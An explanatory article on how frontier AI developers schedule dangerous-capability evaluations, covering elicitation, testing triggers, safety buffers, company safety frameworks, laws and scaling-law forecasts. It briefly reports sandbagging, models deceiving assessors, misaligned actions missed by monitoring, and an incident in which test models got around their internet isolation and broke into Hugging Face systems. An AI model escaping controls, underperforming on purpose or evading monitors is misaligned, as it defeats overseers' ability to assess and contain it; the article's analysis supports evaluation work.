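# Integrating capability evaluations into AI development schedules

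## How frontier models are built and tested

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new ones for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. The most common concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. A model might be able to break into a company's network but never attempt it, so developers study what models tend to do separately, using alignment evaluations that check whether a model behaves as intended and stays within its authorised limits.

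Fitting these tests into a development schedule means deciding which version of a model to test, when to test it, and who must act on the result. Models change throughout development, so it helps to follow one from the beginning.

### From small experiments to release

Developers begin by training small models to compare designs and datasets before they commit to a large run. The frontier model does not exist yet, so testers have only a plan and the results from the small models. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes research and testing teams reviewing planned runs together for signs of a large jump in ability: a big increase in computing power, a better algorithm, a new kind of input, or a place in the company's most capable product line. If the teams expect a jump, they may work through the possible threats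 in advance and recommend changes, including to the training data.

The model then goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The first checkpoints are the earliest versions of the model that anyone can test. But a model fresh from pre-training continues a text rather than following instructions, so its score on a benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) may be a poor guide to what the finished model will do.

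Testers can measure perplexity this early. It captures how well the model predicts a body of text, such as a collection of biology papers, and is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each actual next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, and a lower figure suggests a better grasp of the material. Perplexity can serve as a leading indicator, a quick measurement taken early or often to show when fuller testing is needed. Nobody can yet reliably translate such numbers into real-world abilities, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, but a sharp break from the pattern of earlier models is still worth investigating.

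Post-training covers everything after pre-training. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Post-training shapes behaviour and adds skills such as using tools or reasoning at length about a problem. The checkpoints it produces follow instructions, so many more evaluations become informative. It has also made releases more frequent, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, attributes to advances in reasoning that unlock new abilities with less training than before.

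Before a model is released to the public, the developer's staff usually use it for work other than testing it, which is called internal use. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research the model stays in an isolated environment. During internal deployment it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure.

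OpenAI runs alignment evaluations before the model leaves isolation. Some test for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of past work from Codex, the company's coding assistant, and measure how the new model tends to behave in the same situations. Internal use then produces a record of the model doing ordinary work, which no earlier stage can supply.

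Eventually the developer chooses a release candidate, the checkpoint it intends to release if that checkpoint passes the remaining tests. Much of the heaviest testing happens at this stage because the version tested should match the version customers will get. Some developers are trying to test a nearby checkpoint instead and then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes were small. The Frontier Model Forum does not consider this reliable yet.

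External release brings a much larger and less predictable set of users, some of whom will try to misuse the model. OpenAI runs further safety tests beforehand, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and publishes the results in a document called a system card. Testing can continue after release, because people can get more out of a model over time even when its weights stay the same.

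### Elicitation

A model that fails to find a security flaw in a piece of software may lack the skill. It may also have refused because its safety training led it to turn down such requests, had no tool for running code, or run out of time. A low score is therefore very hard to interpret without elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability in a test through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more running time.

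OpenAI's framework calls for testing a model at its most capable settings, in a version that almost never refuses, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work through many steps). Attackers with few resources can often get past refusals with a clever prompt or light fine-tuning, so a test that ends when the model refuses measures the safeguard rather than the model's underlying ability.

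The Frontier Model Forum says testers should match the effort a realistic adversary would invest and the resources it could obtain. That is sensible, though it turns the technical question of how much effort is enough into a judgement about adversaries. Testers also have to consider sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation.

An evaluation can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, because even careful testers may fail to bring it out with the tools they have. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Prompting methods and tools often improve quickly once a model is public, so people may be able to elicit abilities months later that they could not at launch. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers leave a margin for improvement or treat a result as valid only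 for a limited time.

### Three types of assessment

Developers combine evaluations with expert judgement to decide whether a model has a dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways to do this.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model that the developer judged safe to release, the developer can infer that the new one poses no greater biological risk. This is quick because software can run most of the tests, but the inference is only as reliable as the earlier judgement about the older model. It is also less reliable near a level of concern, where a small gain on a benchmark might correspond to a meaningful gain in dangerous ability. The method is least useful for models that outperform all their predecessors, which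 are the ones that worry people.

A developer may test a model with a bottleneck assessment. Domain experts first identify a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers. In biology, one candidate is working out why a laboratory procedure has failed, which novices find hard even with written instructions. Testers then give the model troubleshooting questions in virology and compare its answers with those of trained professionals. If the model falls well short, they take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The main weakness of this method is that the experts may choose the wrong bottleneck. A model that is poor at inventing new biological threats, for example, might still help an attacker in a way nobody thought to test.

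A threat simulation assessment depends less on that choice, because it plays out a substantial part of the threat from end to end. Researchers might ask novices to carry out a harmless stand-in for the steps of making a pathogen, giving one group access to the model and the other only ordinary online resources. The difference between the two groups' success rates, called uplift, measures how much the model helped. This is the most direct evidence of the three, but a study with few participants can miss a real effect. Researchers who give every participant a laboratory, materials and a clear goal also remove obstacles that a real attacker would face. These studies cost so much that the Frontier Model Forum doubts whether developers should run one for every model, and suggests periodic studies of the overall risk instead.

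Developers often run different evaluations in parallel, although in principle they would start with the least resource-intensive one and work upwards only until they could rule out the danger. Evaluations take anywhere from days to considerably longer, which also constrains the development schedule.

### Thresholds and safeguards

A test result has little effect unless someone decided beforehand what should follow from it. Developers set this out in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards.

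*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the practice of publishing safety frameworks to September 2023, when Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The idea came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI published its original Preparedness Framework that December (OpenAI, 2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Of those twelve policies, nine set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development and seven dealt with elicitation (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

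OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds show how evaluation results can affect a model's development and release. Under the 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then apply strong security controls to the model, protect it against misuse before external release, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model can reach the higher threshold, Critical, by finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help. Critical capabilities require safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards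 that meet the Critical standard.

A High result mainly constrains deployment, while a Critical result constrains training. A developer that learns of a Critical result only from testing the release candidate cannot comply with the threshold, because most of the development it was meant to govern has already happened.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, named Astra as the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was already revising the framework that defines this threshold. Two weeks earlier, the company had said that the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

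### The scheduling problem

Tests run early in development measure an unfinished model. Post-training may later add the skill that the testers were looking for, and the prompts and tools that bring out the model's best work may not exist yet, so a reassuring early result can be wrong about the released model. Late tests measure a model close to the released one but leave little time to act. If the result is bad, the developer may need to build new safeguards or retrain the model shortly before launch, with customers waiting. Earlier results give the developer time to plan safeguards and may reduce the total amount of testing.

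The best time to evaluate a model depends on the risk. People with few resources can usually misuse a model only once it is widely available, so the Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers can address this risk closer to release. That reasoning does not apply to dangers that can arise while the model is still in the laboratory. The model might act on its own in unexpected ways or deceive the people assessing it, or a sophisticated adversary might steal its weights and use them to do serious damage. A developer that can quickly restrict a model after launch may gather some of its evidence then, but this helps only with harms that build up gradually.

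Frequent updates make the timing harder still. When a company improves a model with more post-training, it has to decide whether the old test results still apply. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates if they bring unexpectedly significant increases in capability. This rule is reasonable, but somebody has to notice the increase before the rule can apply. The framework also covers some systems that OpenAI deploys only internally, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

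OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. It also replayed a small set of the problem cases with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the actions that the monitoring missed to be low in severity.

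A more serious case came in the same month, before any staff had begun using the model day to day. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. 日本時事新聞 reported that the main one involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A testing schedule planned backward from release dates would not have included it. OpenAI's monitoring was also not running on that model. According to Constantin, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

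OpenAI has since moved more of its checks to earlier in development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

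## Rules that decide when a model must be tested

Developers under pressure to ship can usually find a reason to put off a test, so safety frameworks often name events, called triggers, that require them to run one. The main triggers are growth in training computation, the passage of time, a development milestone, a warning score on an earlier test, and a material change to a model already in use. Frameworks tend to combine several triggers because each misses changes that another would catch.

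### What sets off a test

Under a compute trigger, a developer must test a model once training compute has grown by a set factor. Measuring only raw compute would miss a lot of progress, since better algorithms and data produce a stronger model from the same amount of compute. Developers therefore use effective compute, which adjusts for these improvements. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a K-fold increase in effective compute means that performance on relevant tasks has improved as much as it would have if the developer had trained the baseline model with K times the compute. Anthropic planned to track this during pre-training, on datasets in areas such as coding and science, but it described the method as an open research question.

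Suppose effective compute grows g-fold a year. After t years it has grown by a factor of g^t, so a trigger set at k-fold growth fires every

t = ln k / ln g years.

Suppose compute grows tenfold a year. A 4x trigger then requires a test about every 7.2 months. At a hundredfold a year, it requires one every 3.6 months. The main attraction of a compute trigger is that tests become more frequent when progress speeds up, without anyone having to amend the policy. In practice, though, compute grows less smoothly than the formula assumes. One large training run may pass the 4x mark well before it ends, so Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its policy, also applied the trigger during training.

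A time trigger catches improvements that barely show up in training compute, such as better prompts, new tools and light fine-tuning. In 2024 Anthropic counted these in calendar months because it had no metric for their effect. But a six-month interval does not get shorter when models improve faster.

Milestone triggers tie testing to a step in development, such as the start of internal use or a public release. They are easy to enforce because everybody in the company knows when a release is coming, and the results reach people who are about to make a decision. But a model can gain abilities for months without reaching a milestone, and some models, like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in, are never meant for release.

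An alert threshold is a test score that the developer sets low enough for a model to reach it before the capability threshold. In the autonomy example in Anthropic's 2023 policy, testers choose tasks that take a domain expert roughly two to eight hours and give the model ten tries at each. One success in ten counts as a pass, on the reasoning that developers can probably improve a 10% success rate quickly. A model that passes half the tasks sets off the alert. Both cutoffs are set low to give an early warning.

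Frameworks also treat material changes after release as triggers for testing, since new tools or fine-tuning can make old test results misleading. Safeguards can also weaken. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary from ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. Testing the model's abilities would not have revealed the gap, because it was in the safeguards around the model.

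### How large the safety buffer must be

The safety buffer is the margin between the alert threshold and the capability threshold. It has to cover all the progress that happens before the developer can respond. Take an ability that doubles every D months, with tests T months apart and safeguards that take L months to put in place. In the worst case, a model scores just under the alert threshold on one test. Models then improve for T months before the next test catches them, and for another L months while the developer installs safeguards. Ability grows by a factor of

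2^((T+L)/D)

over that period, so the alert threshold must sit at least that far below the capability threshold.

One ability that researchers measure this way is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Suppose a capability threshold lies at a time horizon of 16 hours. All figures below are illustrative.

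| Months between tests (T) | Months to install safeguards (L) | Doubling time in months (D) | Buffer factor | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 8 hours |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 4.8 hours |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 4 hours |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 11.3 | 1.4 hours |

Because the relationship is exponential, a long interval between tests lowers the alert threshold far more when progress is fast. In the last row, the alert would go off at tasks of under an hour and a half, so early that staff might reasonably ignore it. A developer in that position would do better to test more often or to build the safeguards in advance, which brings L close to zero. Pausing development when the alert goes off has a similar effect. L also includes the time spent running and interpreting the test.

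Anthropic's first policy used the same reasoning with effective compute in place of a doubling time. It set a 6x buffer and a 4x testing interval so that training could continue safely during evaluations. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert threshold, its effective compute grows 4x before the next test, and a factor of 1.5 remains (6 divided by 4). At tenfold growth a year, 1.5x takes about 2.1 months. That seems like enough time to finish the tests and pause the run, provided the alert threshold really was 6x below the dangerous level.

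### Anthropic's rule since 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every 4x jump in effective compute and every three months. It expected that riskier models might need stricter rules, such as testing after every 2x jump. It would pause training if a model set off an alert during testing and the matching safeguards were not ready.

The October 2024 version kept the 4x figure and doubled the time allowed between assessments. Anthropic would first run a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively. A model met that standard if its effective compute had risen 4x or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.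 Ideally, the testing and the decision would take about a month.

If effective compute grew at anywhere near tenfold a year, the time limit would have triggered testing before the 4x threshold did under both versions of the rule, except in the case of very large single runs. Reaching 4x first would have required growth of more than 256-fold a year under the original three-month limit and more than 16-fold under the revised six-month limit. The revision doubled the longest permitted gap between full rounds of testing.

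Anthropic's reason was that the three-month interval had forced its teams to keep running evaluations instead of improving them. According to Anthropic's update log (2026), the company finished its latest evaluations three days late, which it said allowed better elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the team had not designed its tests to establish the 6x buffer, because nobody could predict a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

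The new policy dropped the 6x requirement and asked for informal forecasts of how much models would improve before the next round, which is more honest than setting a precise number with no basis. But the 4x interval had made sense because it was smaller than 6x, and without that buffer there is no obvious reason to prefer 4x to 3x or 8x. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety policies, called the 2024 update a step backwards because Anthropic had moved from precise commitments towards qualitative ones. Anthropic would presumably reply that its best tests changed too quickly to fix in advance, the reason it gave for no longer having its board approve specific evaluations beforehand.

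Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) replaced the testing interval with a publishing interval. Anthropic now issues a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. The policy dropped the 4x trigger and no longer ties testing to any particular amount of training. Some testing is still needed by each deadline because a Risk Report must include evaluation results.

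Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by saying that the capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Testing more often would not have solved this, because the most informative test took longer than a generation of models lasts.

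The company also argued that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies could set the pace. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3 keeps a commitment to delay only in certain scenarios that depend on competitors, though Anthropic may still choose to pause in others.

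### The triggers in version 3.4

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Anthropic must publish:

- a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication;
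- a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public;
- a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public.

The 30 days for an internal model start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff start using the model, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline. Any model that Anthropic uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically falls within the scope of the next Risk Report. This rule is firmer because it depends on use and leaves less to judgement. Under version 3.0, an internal model was in scope if it posed significant additional risks of any kind covered by the thresholds, including help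 with chemical and biological weapons. The scope has since narrowed, and risks from such weapons no longer bring an internal model into scope by themselves.

Even when a developer publishes a risk report on time, outside review may come months after the date the report covers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's second report, which described the company's models as of July 15. Anthropic published that report on August 14, 30 days later and nearly six months after the first. METR published its review on November 5, almost four months after the July date. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had disputed the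 first report, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as crossing a threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if overall AI progress is twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. This second condition is not met if AI greatly accelerates research but other factors slow it down and leave the overall pace flat. Anthropic has revised this definition more than once and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

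Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the alert threshold. She drew on a separate investigation of Anthropic's research by METR, where she works, but did not take part in it. The investigation found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that automation was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing. Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence. The company said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The disagreement about dates matters, even though it looks fairly small, because an alert threshold exists to get the date right.

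A doubling of progress is also when a compute trigger would have helped. Anthropic illustrates doubling with an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year and then grows 81-fold. The old 4x trigger would fire every 7.6 months at the normal rate and every 3.8 months at the doubled rate. A six-month limit would allow a threefold increase between reports at the normal rate and a ninefold increase at the doubled rate. Anthropic can report sooner, but the timetable doesn't require it to.

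Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Models that the company holds back cannot set off the public-deployment trigger, so until releases resume, the timing of its public risk analyses depends on the internal-use trigger and the regular reports.

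### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew 6x and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 6x increase takes 9.3 months. The 2025 version instead relies on alert thresholds, which are set to flag that a model may reach a capability threshold before the next round of tests. If faster progress makes the buffer inadequate, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. The buffer formula uses the same reasoning, but Google DeepMind has not published values for T, L or D, so outsiders cannot check the size of the margin it intends to keep.

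OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations as often as necessary to catch significant changes, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that would mean a test every 3.6 months, the strictest compute trigger of the three companies. The 2025 framework ties testing mainly to milestones and material changes. It uses quick automated evaluations as alerts, which can lead to slower investigations by experts. The stage reviews OpenAI described in November 2026 add further milestones.

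All three companies have moved from fixed numbers towards judgement. Their reasons are reasonable, because effective compute is hard to measure and a number chosen in 2023 may not suit 2026. But an employee or a journalist can point to a missed 4x deadline more easily than to a breach of a rule based on judgement, because people can disagree about whether a model is "significantly more capable".

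*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally failed to specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development, so it is unclear both when a trigger applies and what happens when it does.

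### Whether warning signs appear early enough

The buffer formula assumes that ability grows steadily and that the test measures the right thing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should have to openly state and defend assumptions like these. Other examples are that the developer has identified all the important threats, that its test tasks are good proxies for the real danger, and that it has elicited the model's full ability. Forecasting from today's models to future ones requires further assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, and that regulators should require a halt to development when a developer fails to justify them.

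An alert threshold depends on the assumption that some measurable skill appears well before the dangerous one. Anthropic was fairly relaxed about this in 2024, reasoning that capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, though it said it might need quantitative predictions later. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed possible sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its misalignment analysis. If a single training run quadruples an ability, a twofold buffer fails even when the developer tests on schedule.

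Tests can also become too easy. The ai.rud.is commentary notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that further improvement barely showed. The biology tests had a related problem. Once every new model passes and triggers the alert, the alert no longer helps distinguish a modest advance from a dangerous one. Developers then need harder tests, which take time to build.

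*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a simulation of this kind of monitoring. In the simulation, testing can fail in two ways. Estimates can be biased, so that decision-makers think an AI model is less dangerous than it is, or detection can lag, so that they learn about a crossed threshold long after the fact. Both failures arise from uncertainty about how capabilities develop and from competition between developers. Because the simulation is theoretical, it can show how delays harm policy but not how long the delays are at any real company.

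The distinction helps in judging Anthropic's 2024 decision, because bias and lag can be converted into each other. If a model's true ability is b times its measured ability, the warning comes D × log2(b) months late, where D is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of four months, as before, weak elicitation that hides a sixth of the model's ability (b = 1.2) delays the warning by about a month, while finishing three days late allows less than 2% extra growth. Anthropic was probably right to miss its deadline by three days for the sake of better elicitation.

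Adding three months to the interval is a much bigger concession, because ability grows by a factor of about 1.7 in that time. The longer interval is worthwhile only if rushed tests would have understated the model's ability by at least that much. That can happen when testers leave out important techniques, but Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation in its earlier tests was low. If it was right, the case for waiting is weaker. A developer could also avoid most of this tradeoff by running cheap automated tests often and slow, careful ones less often. The preliminary assessments in the 2024 policy partly did this.

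### Legal duties

Anthropic says voluntary frameworks informed laws in the European Union, California and New York. These laws make some of the voluntary testing triggers mandatory but let developers set most of the numbers.

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers models that pose systemic risk, comes closest to a full testing schedule. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market. They must also run lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, at trigger points they define and justify in their own frameworks. The Code suggests basing these points on factors such as time, training compute, development stage or level of user access.

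A signatory must also update its report on a model when it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for the model's safety. If a deliberate change to the model is the cause, the signatory must finish the update before releasing the change. It must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe to a model already assessed.

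California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on milestones. Large frontier developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Their frameworks must explain how they review those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. They also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law sets no compute trigger for repeating an assessment and no minimum interval between tests.

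New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers there must also publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and they decide how often to test. In both states, a developer takes on real legal risk if it writes a precise testing trigger into its framework, but little if the trigger is vague. Lawmakers presumably wanted flexibility, but this gives developers a reason to avoid rules that outsiders can check.

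Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further, proposing legislation that would include risk assessment and testing requirements, and speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Speed limits would need an agreed measure of how fast capabilities are growing, and Anthropic has struggled to settle on one even for its own policy.

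## Predicting a training run's results from smaller runs

A compute trigger fires only after a developer has used the compute. If the developer could forecast a model's abilities before training it, it could book testers and start on safeguards months earlier. Developers can already forecast a model's loss fairly well from smaller models. But predicting dangerous skills from the loss takes further steps, and the forecasts get less reliable at each one.

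### From compute to loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Loss falls along a fairly regular curve as compute grows, and researchers call this curve a scaling law. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, write it as

L(C) = E + λC^(−η)

Here C is the training compute in FLOPs (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), and L(C) is the loss on text that the developer kept out of training. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes because text is never fully predictable. λ sets the overall size of the remaining, reducible loss, and η sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−η), so if η is 0.15, the reducible loss falls by about 29%. Plotted against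 compute on logarithmic axes, the reducible loss forms a straight line, which the developer extends to the planned run.

Compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The same compute can pay for a large model trained briefly or a small one trained for a long time, and these usually end at different losses. Many forecasts therefore use N and D separately:

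L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the small runs. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models on three datasets to test this sort of extrapolation. They predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, using runs that took 300 times less compute.

Developers can extrapolate from small models only if they train those models well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. At each size they tried different combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations per size they could see no scaling law, and with 16 they still could not estimate one. The curve appeared at 64 combinations but became accurate only at 256. Small models are much more sensitive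 to these settings than large ones, so a developer that tunes them too little may wrongly conclude that a model's progress is unpredictable. Even with a good fit, small errors compound as the developer extends the curve.

### From loss to a task score

A safety team cares about what a model can do, so it has to turn the loss into a score on some task. The usual method has two steps. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first predict the task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. They then convert it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which one can write as

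Acc(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

b is roughly the score from guessing, and a is the difference between that and the top score. L₀ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between the two, and k is the steepness of the curve.

Suppose a developer has trained three small models and plans a run of 10^24 FLOPs. The benchmark's questions have four options, so b = 0.25 and a = 0.75. Measuring compute in units of 10^20 FLOPs, the developer fits E = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and η = 0.15 in the first step, and k = 12 and L₀ = 0.75 in the second. (These numbers are illustrative, and real forecasts use more models.) For the planned run, C is 10,000, so

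L = 0.5 + 0.6 × 10,000^(−0.15) = 0.651

Acc = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(12 × (0.651 − 0.75))) = 82.5%

| Run | Compute (FLOPs) | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10^20 | 1.100 | 26.1% |
| Small | 10^21 | 0.925 | 33.2% |
| Small | 10^22 | 0.801 | 51.4% |
| Planned | 10^24 | 0.651 | 82.5% |

Suppose the planned model finishes with a loss of 0.70 instead. Its accuracy is 73.4%, so an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss makes the accuracy forecast nine points too high. The same error at a loss of 1.10 would have changed the forecast by less than one point, because the curve is nearly flat there. If the developer had set its alert threshold at 80%, the forecast would have predicted an alert that the model did not trigger. An equally small error in the other direction could make the forecast miss an alert.

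Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on two models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They trained a "ladder" of 16 smaller models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1% of the two targets' compute. On four of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, their forecasts were within two points for both models. The average error across all eight was about four points, though on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the error was about 17% of the true score. The middle step seems to make the forecasts more accurate, since predicting accuracy directly from model size and data gave average errors of more than 30 points.

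A model's average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than its performance on a single task. Gadre and colleagues forecast a model's average error rate over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using runs that took one-twentieth of the compute. But a safety team rarely wants an average, because a model could match its forecast average and still be unexpectedly good at troubleshooting virology experiments.

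### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts of a frontier model's training results. Shortly after training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of internal code. It did so using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, without any partial results from the GPT-4 run.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used the formula

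−(average log of pass rate) = aC^(−b)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work, and a and b are positive constants. Taking the logarithm makes slow early progress visible, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered a prediction of the model's performance on each group. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four of the others were almost as accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

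The 15 missing problems matter more for safety than the easy ones. OpenAI could not estimate a pass rate for a problem that its small models never solved, so the method works only on skills that small models show at least occasionally. A new dangerous skill may well be one that small models never show. The report also describes a reasoning task on which earlier models got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 improved. Extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

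Meta made a similar forecast for its largest Llama 3 model, which had 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company trained small models with up to 10^22 FLOPs each, while the 405B model took 3.8 × 10^25, or 3,800 times as much. Before pre-training the 405B model, Meta used the two-step method to predict its score on ARC-Challenge, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

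To map loss to accuracy, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which it had trained with much more compute than the small runs. This gave it accuracy data at losses that the small runs never reached. A developer cannot use older models this way to forecast a skill that no existing model has.

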